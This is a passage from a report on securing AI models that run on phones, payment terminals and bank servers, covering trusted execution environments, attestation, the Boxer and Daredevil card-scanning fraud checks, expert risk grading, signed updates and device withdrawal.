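ShadowNet reordered and transformed the exposed weights, but Li and colleagues recovered 95% of them by comparing them with the public model. Additional training often changes a model only slightly, so a disguised group of weights can still closely resemble its public original. A newer system, ArrowCloak, randomises the direction of each group to prevent this comparison. According to *Amulet* (2025), ArrowCloak takes about 1.5 times as long as TSQP to produce a result.

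### Language models in a phone's TEE

Wang and colleagues put an entire language model in TrustZone. The largest they tested, Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights, needs 8.4 gigabytes of memory, while ordinary phones have at most 24. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the TEE has to claim the memory when the user asks a question and release it afterwards.

Running a model inside protected hardware is very slow with a simple implementation. Before the model can start, the phone spends 11.6 seconds on setup, including 2.3 seconds preparing the software, up to 4.2 seconds clearing an unbroken block of memory, and 0.9 seconds decrypting the weights. Most of the remaining time is spent reading the weights from storage. The main processor then needs 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

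TZ-LLM reduces the loading time by having the phone load and decrypt later layers while it calculates earlier ones, which is possible because a model uses its weights in a known order. The system also lets the TEE use the AI accelerator, which processed prompts 12.5 times faster than the main processor. The accelerator's ordinary control software has about 60,000 lines of code, and putting it all inside the TEE would add many potential flaws. Wang and colleagues left most of it outside and put only about 1,000 lines inside, enough to take over the chip for a protected job.

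The first word of the answer took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than in an unprotected version that also overlapped its loading, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These delays would be acceptable in a bank's assistant. However, the tests used a development board, and the design requires operating system changes that a bank can't make. Huang and colleagues also describe FlexServe, which protects memory in small pages so the phone doesn't have to clear one large block.

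Llama-3-8B is public, so a bank would mainly need to protect the small set of additional weights it trained on its own data. TEESlice can keep just these weights in the TEE. In tests on transformers, the type of network behind language models, such weights accounted for about 0.09% of the computation, although most of those tests used images.

Pads are harder to use with language models. They work when the TEE can calculate the pad's contribution in advance, but a language model also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the prompt. If the values are a and b and the pads are r and t, the graphics chip returns:

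(a + r)(b + t) = ab + at + rb + rt

When pads r and t hide the values a and b, the product of the padded values also contains the terms at, rb and rt. Only rt is known in advance, and removing at and rb takes as much work as the original multiplication. TEESlice therefore trains the model to replace some of these steps with simpler ones. Other designs use pads prepared in advance, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in this approach. One general risk is that designers may reuse pads, because preparing a new one for every value takes a lot of work. If the same pad hides two values, subtracting one padded value from the other reveals the difference between the original values.

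### Attacks on the TEE itself

All of these designs depend on the TEE working. Chips save power by adjusting their voltage and clock speed, and software can control those settings. CLKSCREW (2017) broke TrustZone and Plundervolt (2020) broke SGX by pushing the settings beyond safe limits, causing processor errors during protected calculations. Oesch and colleagues treat both attacks as historical results on particular chips, but the attacks show that an attacker may not have to open a device to break its TEE.

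Recent attacks have concentrated on servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's server TEE, cites BadRAM from 2025 and Battering RAM and TEE.fail from 2026. BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same memory location, which can let an attacker reach protected data through the second address. Battering RAM and TEE.fail use an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists other attacks on Intel and AMD servers, including WireTap, which also uses an interposer, and TDXploit, in which the attacker observes a protected program step by step.

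None of these attacks has been demonstrated on a phone. Interposers would be hard to fit to many phones because the memory sits directly on top of the processor. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so anyone who did tap the connection could read the weights directly. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks for this reason. They also exclude side channels, such as timing and power use, and Li and colleagues exclude both. Side channels can also expose the customer's data. CipherSteal, for example, recovers a protected model's input from patterns in encrypted memory.

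### The cost of masking

Masking protects a chip's secrets from attackers who measure its power use and radio emissions. To multiply a secret weight of 7 by 3, the chip can split the weight into two random pieces, such as 52 and −45, multiply each separately to get 156 and −135, and add the results to get 21. It picks new pieces every time.

Masking, which splits each number into pieces, doubles the work of multiplication and increases the work of other steps even more. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative number, but one piece doesn't show whether the whole number is negative, so the chip needs a longer procedure that never puts the pieces together. Masking also has to cover transfers to and from memory, because one unprotected step can reveal the secret.

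This explains much of the roughly fivefold increase that masking causes in chip area multiplied by running time. For example, the chip could be two and a half times as large and take twice as long. A bank can't redesign its customers' phones, so this type of masking is realistic only for hardware that the bank or its supplier orders, such as payment terminals.

### What the defence research leaves out

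TEEs and masking both mainly protect secrets, which is also the focus of most defence research. Half of the defences in the May 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* address model theft, and none addresses adversarial inputs.

The review's selection table lists 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences, but its introduction gives the total as 71. The difference probably comes from the ten earlier surveys the review discusses separately. The comparison rests on very few attack papers, since only four of the 17 concern theft and six concern adversarial inputs.

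The search may also have exaggerated the imbalance. It covered only papers about on-device models, while much of the research on adversarial inputs applies to models wherever they run. The search terms for defences included TEEs and obfuscation but not adversarial training. The finding is therefore better evidence of a gap in research on models that run on phones than of a lack of defences.

A TEE gives some indirect protection against adversarial inputs, though it doesn't make the model itself harder to fool. An attacker who can't copy the model has to design the inputs on a substitute, and inputs made this way worked far less often in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

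### Which financial uses justify the cost

On customers' phones, a TEE is easiest to justify for a liveness model that a supplier sells to many banks, because one stolen copy exposes them all and the supplier can spread the engineering cost among those banks. A compressed model of a few megabytes might fit entirely in secure memory, which would avoid the risks of splitting it. The TEE would not stop a false camera feed, and the bank would still need evidence that the score it receives came from the TEE.

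A face login on the customer's own phone could benefit from running only its final step in the trusted execution environment (TEE). That step compares two lists of numbers, which needs very little memory. Running it in the TEE would hide the stored face embedding from malware and prevent changes to the match threshold. If the TEE also controlled access to the login key, malware couldn't get the key just by changing the result to "passed".

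A TEE is harder to justify for fraud scoring or lending, because a bank can keep those models on its server. A coupon recommender isn't worth protecting this way either. For an assistant, the TEE would protect the bank's additional weights and the language-model cache, but malware that controls the banking app could still read the conversation in the app.

Payment terminals are more exposed to physical attacks by dishonest merchants. The payment keys alone justify using protected hardware there. Masking a whole model takes about five times the resources, so it would make sense only if the model were small, every terminal used it, and a copy enabled large-scale fraud.

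A branch server can protect a larger model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers that protect the processor, the graphics chips and the connections between them, so a large model doesn't have to be split. Li and colleagues put the price of an earlier chip of this kind at about $30,000 in 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a fast consumer chip. That price could be reasonable for a server that handles many customers' records, but the bank would also have to keep it in a locked room, because the recent interposer attacks target this kind of machine.

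## Checking results computed on a customer's phone

When a customer's phone checks whether a face matches or a payment card is genuine, the bank has to decide whether to trust the result, because the phone may belong to a fraudster. The bank can ask for evidence about the phone's hardware and software, repeat the check itself, or reduce how much a fraudster can gain from a single faked result. Card scanning is the best-documented case, because developers of card-scanning software have published results from hundreds of real apps.

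### From the challenge to the server's decision

Remote attestation gives a server signed evidence of which hardware and software a device is running. Following the general procedure in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), a bank could use it in a face check like this:

1. The bank's server sends the phone a challenge, a one-time random number that rules out old replies.
2. The phone measures its software, typically by calculating hashes of what it has loaded.
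3. The phone's protected hardware signs the measurements together with the challenge.
4. A verifier, which may be the bank or the phone's manufacturer, checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements.
5. The bank's server accepts the face check, asks for more proof of identity or refuses.

The manufacturer has to vouch for the signing key, since otherwise a program that imitates a phone could sign false measurements.

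Apple's service for iPhones is App Attest. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the app's server verifies one attestation, stores the public key it contains, and later uses that key to check shorter signed messages, called assertions. Each assertion carries a counter, so the server can reject an old one. A bank could have the app put the face score in an assertion.

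Google's Play Integrity, available on most Android phones, returns separate results for the user's account, the app and the device (*Overview of the Play Integrity API*). Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels for the device. "Basic" means the request came from a physical Android device, possibly with an altered operating system. "Device" means the phone started a certified system with a locked bootloader. On Android 13 and later, "strong" also requires a security update within the past year.

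| Part of the check | What a valid reply shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| App | The phone loaded the copy that the bank released | Whether someone altered it in memory afterwards |
| Operating system | On Android, the phone started an approved system | Whether malware has since exploited a flaw in it |
| Camera input | Nothing directly | Whether the pictures came from the lens |
| Result | If the app had it signed, nobody changed it on the way to the server | Whether the model really computed it |

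### Weaknesses of current attestation services

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that current services measure an app only when it loads. In a small laboratory test reported in *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android* (Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues), Play Integrity detected altered apps and phones whose owners had removed the system's restrictions. Changing the app while it ran triggered no further warning. But the results table shows that the app or the device had already failed another check in every one of those runs, so the test doesn't show that an attacker can alter a running app and still pass every check. The test also showed that the bank's server has to reject reused challenges itself.

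Attestation also does little to detect an attack on a victim's phone, because malware such as Herodotus can operate a genuine banking app on a genuine phone. To help detect this, Google offers an optional signal that another app may be able to view the screen or control the device.

Many banking apps don't use these services. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched 12,847 Android apps with "bank" in their package names and found no trace of Google's attestation services in 89.7% of them. Of the other 1,326 apps, 75.8% referred only to SafetyNet, an older service that Google shut down in January 2025. The count weights a tiny bank's neglected app the same as a large bank's app, and it excludes services from phone makers such as Samsung. But the apps without Play Integrity were also less likely to run their own checks for altered phones (51.6% against 86.0%), so their developers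 don't seem to have simply chosen a different defence.

Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* reports 80% less unauthorized use on average in apps that use Play Integrity features than in other apps. Companies that adopt the service are probably more careful about security in general, so attestation may account for only part of the difference.

### Boxer's card checks

In many apps, stolen card details are enough to make a payment. If the cardholder disputes it, the card company takes the money back from the app's operator (a chargeback) and adds a fee. When a payment looks suspicious, the app can ask the user to scan the physical card instead of blocking every such payment. Most honest customers can do this because they have the card with them, while a fraudster usually has only a list of numbers.

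*Boxer* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) describes a scanner that checks payment cards using models on the customer's phone. Two models read the card number, which must match the one on record. Another finds design elements such as the bank's logo, which must fit the number's first six digits because those identify the issuing bank. A Chase number beside a Bank of America logo therefore fails. The last model looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen, such as the wavy interference patterns that appear in photos of screens. The phone sends the server a list of what the models found, but no image, and the server applies these rules.

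Din and colleagues expected good fakes to pass the image checks. They had a fake card printed on plastic for $35, and the scanners of three other apps and a commercial anti-fraud product accepted it. Boxer therefore also counts how many cards users add on each device, because fraudsters need many stolen cards to make money but don't want to buy a new phone for every few cards.

The count has to survive a reset of the phone. Apple lets an app's operator store two bits per iPhone on Apple's servers. Two bits hold only four values, so Boxer uses each value to represent a range of counts. If an app expects at most 11 cards per phone in a month, the ranges are 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11. If a fraudster adds four cards and then resets the phone, Boxer's count returns to zero. Apple's bits still indicate 3–5, so Boxer sets the count to five, the top of that range. An honest customer who reinstalls the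 app may lose a little of their allowance in the same way. Boxer clears all counts monthly, partly to protect people who buy used phones.

Android now has a similar feature, Device Recall, which stores three bits of data that survive a factory reset, according to *Why Google’s new “Device Recall” API is a step forward* by Fingerprint, a company that sells its own device identification.

### What Boxer caught

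By 2020, developers had integrated Boxer into 323 apps and put it into production in tens of them, and its basic scanner had read over 10 million cards. The evidence that Boxer catches fraud comes from much smaller samples.

In one app, Din and colleagues randomly picked ten devices that had reached the limit of six cards in a month and checked their transactions by hand. Fraudsters had used all ten. They used four to pay with stolen cards, three to test whether stolen card numbers worked, and three to abuse the way the app pre-authorised payments. Seven had been reset, which would have defeated an ordinary count. The app was only recording the counts at the time, so Boxer detected these attacks without stopping them. If only 74% of devices that reached the limit belonged to fraudsters, a random sample of ten would consist entirely of fraudsters' devices one time in 20. Nobody measured how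 much fraud stayed below the limit.

Another sample covered 45 users whom an app suspected of fraud. Thirty-five left without scanning, and the app's operator judged all of them to be fraudsters. Eight of the ten who scanned passed, and Boxer wrongly rejected one honest user. The paper bases its claim that Boxer recovers 89% of good users on these eight out of nine. None of the eight had a chargeback one week after the sampling ended, but cardholders can take much longer to dispute a payment.

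Most real attackers were unsophisticated. In a sample of attacks, 97% of users showed no card or one with the wrong number, so comparing the numbers was enough to stop them. About 3% showed a card on a screen. Boxer missed the only clearly edited card.

### Daredevil and the summary it sends

Boxer's threat model assumes that the attacker has complete card details but not the card, and Boxer aims to make fraud unprofitable rather than impossible. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) warns that an attacker can tamper with the app, the video or the models in Boxer's successor, Daredevil, because the models run on the phone. Daredevil scans both sides of the card and sends a summary of the models' output to a server, which makes the final decision.

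The server can check only whether that summary is consistent. Nothing in it is secret from a fraudster who has the card number and can find out what that bank's cards look like. The server therefore relies on attestation to show that the summary came from a real scan, and Din and colleagues describe attestation as an ongoing arms race. They accepted this risk to keep card images off the server. A card's contactless chip would be stronger evidence, because it can answer a challenge with a secret key that isn't printed on the card, but many cheap phones can't read one.

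In a three-month live test, an international app sent 12,474 suspicious transactions to Daredevil, which passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Twelve of the passed transactions, or 0.16%, led to chargebacks. Din and colleagues call this the false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of all frauds that were missed. That share depends on how many of the blocked users were fraudsters, which the app did not disclose. If all of them were, Daredevil missed 0.25% of the frauds. If only one in ten was, it missed 2.4% and blocked more than 4,000 honest customers.

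In a laboratory test, Daredevil wrongly flagged 7 of 310 scans of real cards. Bouncer Technologies, the company behind both systems, funded the research and employed some of the researchers.

### Success rates on slow phones

Din and colleagues also collected data from 5,085,444 devices across 496 apps in 2019 and 2020. About 3.5 million ran Boxer and 1.6 million ran Daredevil. The users were adding a card to an app, and a scan counted as successful if the phone read the card number. The table covers Android phones only.

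| Images processed per second | Boxer: share of phones | Boxer: success | Daredevil: share of phones | Daredevil: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 44.61% | 31.87% | 4.88% | 37.92% |
| 1 to 2 | 29.70% | 49.97% | 10.10% | 84.08% |
| 2 or more | 25.68% | 68.72% | 85.01% | 91.88% |
| All | 100% | 46.72% | 100% | 88.46% |

Android users whose Boxer scans failed gave up after 16 seconds on average. By then, one of the slowest phones had analysed at most 16 images, any of which could have been blurred or badly lit. On iPhones, Boxer averaged ten images per second and succeeded for 88.60% of users. Most devices in the study were iPhones, so the slow Android phones made up only 4.19% of the total. A company that looked only at Boxer's overall success rate of 84.7% could easily miss the problem on slow Android phones.

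Daredevil reads the number with one model instead of two, so it has 44% fewer weights. It also processes several images at once and runs its fraud models on at most six well-centred images. Speed explains only part of the improvement. If Boxer had kept its success rate in each of the three speed groups but its phones had been spread across them like Daredevil's, its overall rate on Android would have risen from 47% to 65%. The remaining gain, to 88%, came from better results at the same speed, which Din and colleagues attribute mainly to more training data and a more efficient design.

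The two systems also ran on different phones. Xiaomi made 24% of the Android phones in the Boxer group but only 1% in the Daredevil group, so the table may overstate how much Daredevil itself reduced the number of slow phones.

### Honest owners of cheap phones, and fraudsters who imitate them

Suppose an app asks 1,000 Android users to scan their cards, 600 of them honest and 400 fraudulent, with the same mix of phone speeds as in the Boxer study. About 268 honest users have slow phones, and 182 of these fail the scan. If the app skips the scan on slow phones, those 182 get through, but so do about 178 fraudsters. Once fraudsters learned of the exemption, more would get through, and eventually all 400 might, because they can buy a slow phone or make a fast one look slow.

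Din and colleagues argue that adjusting the model's decisions doesn't solve this, because a slow phone never produces the data needed to decide. A faster model helps most people, but even with Daredevil, nearly 5% of Android phones stayed in the slowest group. The owners of those phones need another check that is about as hard to fake.

Attestation creates a similar problem. Google estimates that the one-year update rule reduced the number of "strong" answers by about 14.5%. The phones that lost the label are probably mostly older or cheaper models that no longer receive updates. Google's announcement of the rule, *You can now check whether a device has a recent security update*, suggests using the label for sensitive features such as money transfers, with a fallback for users who can't get it. Fraudsters can use the fallback too, so it must not be much weaker than the label check.

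A bank that requires only the "strong" label can accept a less secure phone and reject a more secure one. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, a phone with Android 11 received the label but phones with Android 13 and 15 did not, probably because the update rule doesn't apply before Android 13. A bank should therefore check the Android version as well as the label.

### Repeating the check on the server

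If the phone sends the pictures, the server can rerun the models and doesn't have to trust the phone's result. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that suppliers of face checks usually have the phone do a first liveness check and the server compare the face with the one on record, ideally after a liveness check of its own. They keep the first check on the phone because analysing every video centrally would take a lot of server capacity and raise privacy concerns.

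The split between phone and server has to be designed carefully. Zhang and colleagues tested the May 2021 versions of 12 apps that represented the leading suppliers, including Alipay, and found all of them vulnerable. In eight, an attacker could pass the phone's liveness check with their own face and have the server compare a photo of the victim instead. The developers have since fixed the flaws, although WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, needed three attempts. The server should run both the liveness check and the face comparison on the same pictures, and confirm that those pictures belong to the current request. Even then, the phone could send the server a false camera feed.

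A repeated card check could use about 300 kilobytes of data, enough for six compressed images of 600 by 375 pixels, the size Daredevil's card reader uses. That makes it a reasonable fallback for slow phones. A liveness video can take several megabytes, and Din and colleagues note that users may have to pay for the data. They also worry that card images on a server could leak in a breach, a risk the bank can reduce by deleting the images after the check.

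The bank could save more by auditing a random sample of checks. The phone would send its result and a hash of the pictures before the server decides whether to request the pictures. Without the hash, a fraudster could wait for an audit and then prepare better pictures. If the server audits 5% of checks, a fraudster who fakes 20 of them has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of avoiding every audit. One who fakes a single loan application has a 95% chance. Random audits therefore suit small, repeated payments better than loans or new accounts.

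A bank could also send the phone test pictures with known answers, a method Oesch and colleagues suggest for monitoring groups of devices. They warn that a compromised device may detect the tests and answer them correctly. A fraudster can run the genuine model on the bank's test pictures and still fake the result of their own check.

### Combining device and account signals

A fraudster can fake one scan more easily than a believable history on the bank's servers, so the bank can combine the attestation result with the age of the account, past payments and the number of cards or accounts on the same device. The bank might let a familiar customer on a phone without the "strong" label make a small payment, but require a server check before a new account receives a loan. Google describes this kind of tiered response, and Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone.

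Counting attested keys also helps detect a fraudster who uses one compromised but genuine phone to obtain attestations for many false ones. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes a fraud metric that approximates the number of keys attested on one device over 30 days. A high count is suspicious, but a fraudster with many phones can keep each phone's count below a suspicious level.

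These signals require little computing power. A Play Integrity request takes from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, depending on whether the phone can reuse recent evidence. The greater risk is to privacy, since a permanent device identifier would let companies track customers. Boxer avoids this by combining Apple's two bits with an identifier that users can reset.

### Proofs of correct inference

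A zero-knowledge proof of correct inference would let the server confirm that a particular model produced the phone's stated score from some picture, without seeing that picture. Changing the score would make the proof invalid.

*Bionetta* (2025), a report by the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, presents a system for making such proofs on phones, with liveness and face checks as intended uses. It treats the model's weights as fixed constants, so multiplying by them adds no conditions to prove, and only steps such as ReLU do. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this reduces the number of conditions from about 200,000 to 3,700. The finished proof is 320 bytes long and quick to verify. However, the weights must be public, so a bank could not keep the model secret.

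Making the proof is still slow. Bionetta needs up to 30 seconds and 3 gigabytes of memory to make one for a small version of MobileNetV2, a standard image model for phones, with pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Daredevil's card reader uses the same basic design, but its pictures have 287 times as many pixels. The phones that struggled to run Boxer could not produce a proof for that model in a reasonable time.

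Proving a large model's results is difficult even on servers. According to *zkComposer* (2026), a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a language model's 64-token response on a machine with 192 processor cores. Producing the response took 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

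Faster proofs would still not show where the video came from. A fraudster could feed the genuine model a fake video and obtain a valid proof of the result. A proof would also add little privacy when a bank has to keep identity records anyway, and the bank could rerun the model on its own servers for a tiny fraction of the cost.

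## Managing the risk across many devices

A bank that knows how to protect one phone still has to protect a million of them and decide which weakness to fix first. Many published risk assessments, especially of Chinese internet finance, set these priorities by combining experts' opinions into a grade. This method takes few resources, but the grade depends on what the experts rated.

### How experts' ratings become a grade

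In fuzzy comprehensive evaluation, a risk can belong partly to several grades. Suppose ten experts rate three risks to a bank's face check. Seven of them rate false camera feeds as a high risk, two as medium and one as low, so this risk gets membership degrees of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The experts also weight each risk by importance.

| Risk | Weight | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False camera feed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
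| Copied model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Late updates | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The total for "high" is 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.49. The maximum membership rule selects the grade with the largest total, so the face check is a high risk.

If the experts worry more about copying and choose weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the totals become 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24, and the grade falls to medium even though the phones haven't changed.

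Experts often set the weights by comparing risks in pairs. If they consider one risk three times as important as another, the two get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With more than two risks, the comparisons can contradict one another, so the method includes a consistency check, though this doesn't test whether the comparisons are correct.

*The Analysis of Fintech Risks in China* (2022) applies this method to 25 risks in seven groups, using the opinions of 30 experts. The totals were 0.2391 for "very high", 0.3802 for "high", 0.2274 for "medium", 0.1294 for "low" and 0.0239 for "very low", so the overall grade was high.

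Technical risk had by far the largest weight of the seven groups, at 0.4397. Within that group, network system security had a weight of only 0.1095, which makes it about 5% of the whole assessment. The heaviest item in the group was "technical ethical risk". The paper's examples of this are hacking and phishing, so it is hard to tell what the experts thought they were weighing.

### The scores of Sun, Wu and Zhao

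*Artificial intelligence technology in internet financial edge computing* (Sun, Wu and Zhao, 2022) reports scores of 0.118 for external technology risk, 0.258 for industry-level risk and 0.407 for financial business risk. Sun, Wu and Zhao cite the maximum membership rule to conclude from the 0.407 score that the risk of China's internet finance is relatively high.

At least as the abstract presents it, this conclusion does not follow. The rule is for choosing between grades such as "high" and "medium", but these three scores belong to three kinds of risk. The largest shows only that financial business scored higher than the other two. The scores also add up to 0.783 rather than 1, so they are not a complete set of membership grades. If they are positions on a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest, 0.407, is below the middle.

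The study's title includes edge computing, but the British Library's record lists its subjects as artificial intelligence, internet finance, financial risk, a logit regression model and coping strategies. The study's scores describe an industry rather than any device, so the low score for technology does not show that a bank's phones or terminals are safe.

*Internet financial risk assessment in China*, which used an expert questionnaire, also found the risk high. Such findings could help a supervisor decide which part of the industry to examine, but they don't cover how long it takes to copy a model from a phone.

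In *Research on Security Evaluation Methods of Edge Computing Information Systems*, Keqi Chen (2025) reviews grading methods for edge systems. Chen warns that the maximum membership rule becomes ambiguous when two grades have similar totals, and can rank systems in the wrong order. Another problem is that nobody checks the experts' initial scores. Chen suggests comparing the grades with the systems' real security, using measures such as the F1 score. This is sensible, but someone would first have to attack the systems to find out how secure they really are, and a bank that had those results would have little need for the grade.

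### Stating the attacker's budget instead

Oesch and colleagues propose that defenders ask what an attacker can get from one device, how the attacker could use it against the others, and how they would notice the attack and recover. The answers, together with the attacker's budget, give a testable claim.

Suppose two payment companies each have 10,000 terminals, and their experts rate both fleets as medium risk. A hired team then extracts the secret key from one terminal at each company, which takes three weeks and costs €20,000 per terminal. The first company uses the same key in every terminal, so the team has exposed all 10,000 for €2 each. The second gives every terminal its own key, so the team has exposed only one.

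The membership table could have included a row for shared keys, but the other rows might have outweighed it. The first company can see from the test result what to change, and another team can repeat the test to check whether the change worked. The result can go out of date quickly, because a cheaper attack may appear the following month. It also covers only the attacks the team tried, and expert ratings remain a reasonable way to choose which attacks to try.

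For AI models, the test should also measure how good the stolen copy is and how often attacks designed on the copy work elsewhere. Oesch and colleagues note that research on edge devices has no consistent basis for comparing such results. They want evaluations to report the defence's overhead as well as the attack's results.

### Terminals, cash machines and cameras

The number of financial devices exposed in a theft can vary widely. In 2012, criminals tampered with one card reader in each of 63 Barnes & Noble bookstores in the US. They needed access to every reader they altered. In response, the company disconnected the readers in all of its nearly 700 stores.

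In late 2013, thieves used a contractor's login details to enter the network of the US retailer Target and install malware on many of its checkout terminals. The malware copied card data from the terminals' memory while it was unencrypted, and the thieves obtained the details of about 40 million cards. An encrypted AI model is also exposed while it is unencrypted in a device's memory.

Attacking cash machines usually takes more physical work. Ploutus, malware that researchers first found in Mexico in 2013, makes a machine pay out cash without a card or a customer's account. Criminals typically have to open the cabinet that holds the machine's computer, and a generic key often fits many machines of the same model. The same malware can work on all of them, but somebody still has to visit each one.

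None of these thefts involved an AI model. The criminals wanted card data or cash, which they could get through the ordinary software. It is hard to find a documented theft from a terminal or cash machine that depended on copying or deceiving a model, so the case for protecting models on these devices rests mostly on laboratory results.

Verkada, a security camera company outside finance, ran AI on its devices. Oesch and colleagues report that in 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras, along with audio recordings, physical addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. The company had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data or control its network properly.

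The hackers obtained administrator access through the company's own support systems, so they did not have to break into the cameras one by one. They also did not attack the cameras' AI models. Giving every camera a different model, or running each model in a TEE, would have made no difference to an intruder who could log in as an administrator.

A bank's branch servers and terminals could have a similar weakness if one maintenance account controls them all. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, and letting no device sign software for the others. The same limits should apply to maintenance staff. For example, an account that can restart terminals in one city does not need permission to install software across the country.

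### Signed updates and old versions

The update system that repairs a bank's devices can also damage all of them, so the devices should accept only updates signed by the supplier. Oesch and colleagues recommend a signed manifest, which lists everything an approved device should be running. It covers the model, the code that prepares its input, the runtime, the accelerator's settings and the permitted versions.

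A model version's signature remains valid even after a flaw is found in that version. If version 7 of a liveness model accepts a printed mask and version 8 fixes this, an attacker who reinstalls version 7 brings the flaw back.

To prevent an attacker from installing an old version, the device records the highest version it has installed and refuses anything lower. After installing version 8, for example, it rejects version 7. The record has to be in protected storage that only allows the number to rise, because otherwise the attacker could reset the number first.

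A company that orders its own terminals can require such storage, but a bank has less control over customers' phones. Android normally refuses to install an older version of an app over a newer one, but the phone's owner can delete the app and then install the old version. The bank's server should therefore set a minimum version and use remote attestation to check which version the phone is running.

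An attacker can also block an update instead of forging one. An expiry date in the manifest can limit this, because once it passes, the device has to obtain a new manifest before it continues. A short expiry time protects better against blocked updates, but it also stops uncompromised devices that have been offline for a few days.

Blocking old versions makes it harder to recover from a faulty update. If version 8 rejects half the bank's customers, the bank cannot send version 7 again. It has to release the old model as version 9, with the mask flaw repaired or with an extra check on the server.

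An update can do a lot of damage without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Sending an update to a small share of devices first would limit such a failure, although any flaw the update fixes would remain on the other devices for longer.

Signatures also do not detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it. Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs with known answers most useful in this case, though a limited set may not include the trigger.

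### Replacing keys

If thieves steal the key used to sign updates, devices will accept harmful software from them as genuine. The supplier can prepare for this with a second key, called a root key, which it keeps offline and uses only to approve or cancel signing keys. After a theft, it uses the root key to approve a new signing key and cancel the stolen one. Devices that do not receive notice of this change will continue to accept software signed with the stolen key.

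The supplier can also require two signatures from keys kept in different places, so that stealing one key is not enough to sign a release. This slows an urgent release a little, since two people have to approve it.

A device can replace the key that identifies it by creating a new key inside its protected hardware and signing it with the old one. This works for routine replacement, but a thief who has copied the old key can use it to sign a key of their own. After a suspected theft, the company needs other proof, such as a technician's visit or a separate key installed at the factory. For a customer's phone, the company could repeat the original identity check on its server.

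### Monitoring and withdrawing a device

Monitoring can combine attestation results, failed test inputs and unusual payment patterns, but most alarms may still be false. Suppose 20 of 100,000 terminals are compromised. A monitoring system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 18 compromised terminals and about 100 uncompromised ones. Disconnecting every flagged terminal would stop about 100 honest merchants from taking card payments.

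The company could first limit the size of payments on a flagged terminal and require the server to approve each one. If further evidence points to tampering, it can cancel the terminal's credentials, stop sending it keys and model updates, and replace it. Direct evidence that the terminal's case has been opened would justify cancelling the credentials immediately, without limiting payments first.

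Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can deliberately trigger a tamper alarm may be able to use the automatic response to shut a device down when it is most needed. For a shop's terminal, that could be the Saturday before Christmas. The terminal should still erase its secret keys on a credible alarm, but the company needs a way to replace it quickly.

Disconnected devices are harder to withdraw because they cannot check whether the server has cancelled their credentials. The company can let each terminal work offline only until a certain time or up to a certain total value of payments. If the limit is €500, a stolen terminal can approve at most €500 in offline payments before it has to contact the server, unless the thief can change the limit.

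To withdraw a customer's phone from the system, the bank refuses the results it sends. This may be enough if the phone belongs to a fraudster. If the owner is a victim of malware, the bank also has to cancel existing logins and give the customer another way to reach their money.

Oesch and colleagues point out that cancelling a device's access cuts it off from future keys and updates but does not recall weights that an attacker has already extracted. If the stolen copy helps the attacker defeat the model on other phones, the bank has to change the model or add another check on all of them, which costs much more than replacing one device.

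### Less time to install a fix

Publishing an update also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it repairs. AI models in 2026 can do much of this comparison and can also search for unreported flaws. A bank can no longer assume that attackers need weeks of scarce expert labour to turn a published fix into a working attack.

The effect depends on how quickly customers update. Suppose a fix for a banking app reaches 40% of a million phones in two days, 75% in a week and 95% in a month. If attackers need a month to build an attack, 50,000 phones are still exposed when they finish, compared with 600,000 if they need two days.

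The bank can use the same kind of AI model to look for flaws before release, but phones still have to install the fix. In the first few days, a control on the server would help more. The bank could reject local face checks from the old version and have those customers send their video to the server until they update. The server would need enough capacity for a sudden increase in checks, which the bank may not have if it moved the checks to phones to save money.

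Terminals can take even longer to update, because a supplier may have to test an update on several hardware models and sometimes have a laboratory review it. A merchant may also postpone installation to avoid interrupting sales. These delays are harder to accept now that attackers act faster.

### Rules in force in December 2026

No rule in the table deals specifically with an AI model on a customer's phone. Their legal force also differs considerably.

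| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since 17 January 2025 | IT security of financial institutions |
| EU AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | Binding from 2 December 2027 | AI for credit scoring and other listed uses |
| PCI standards | Binding mainly through payment-industry contracts | Terminals and phones that accept cards |
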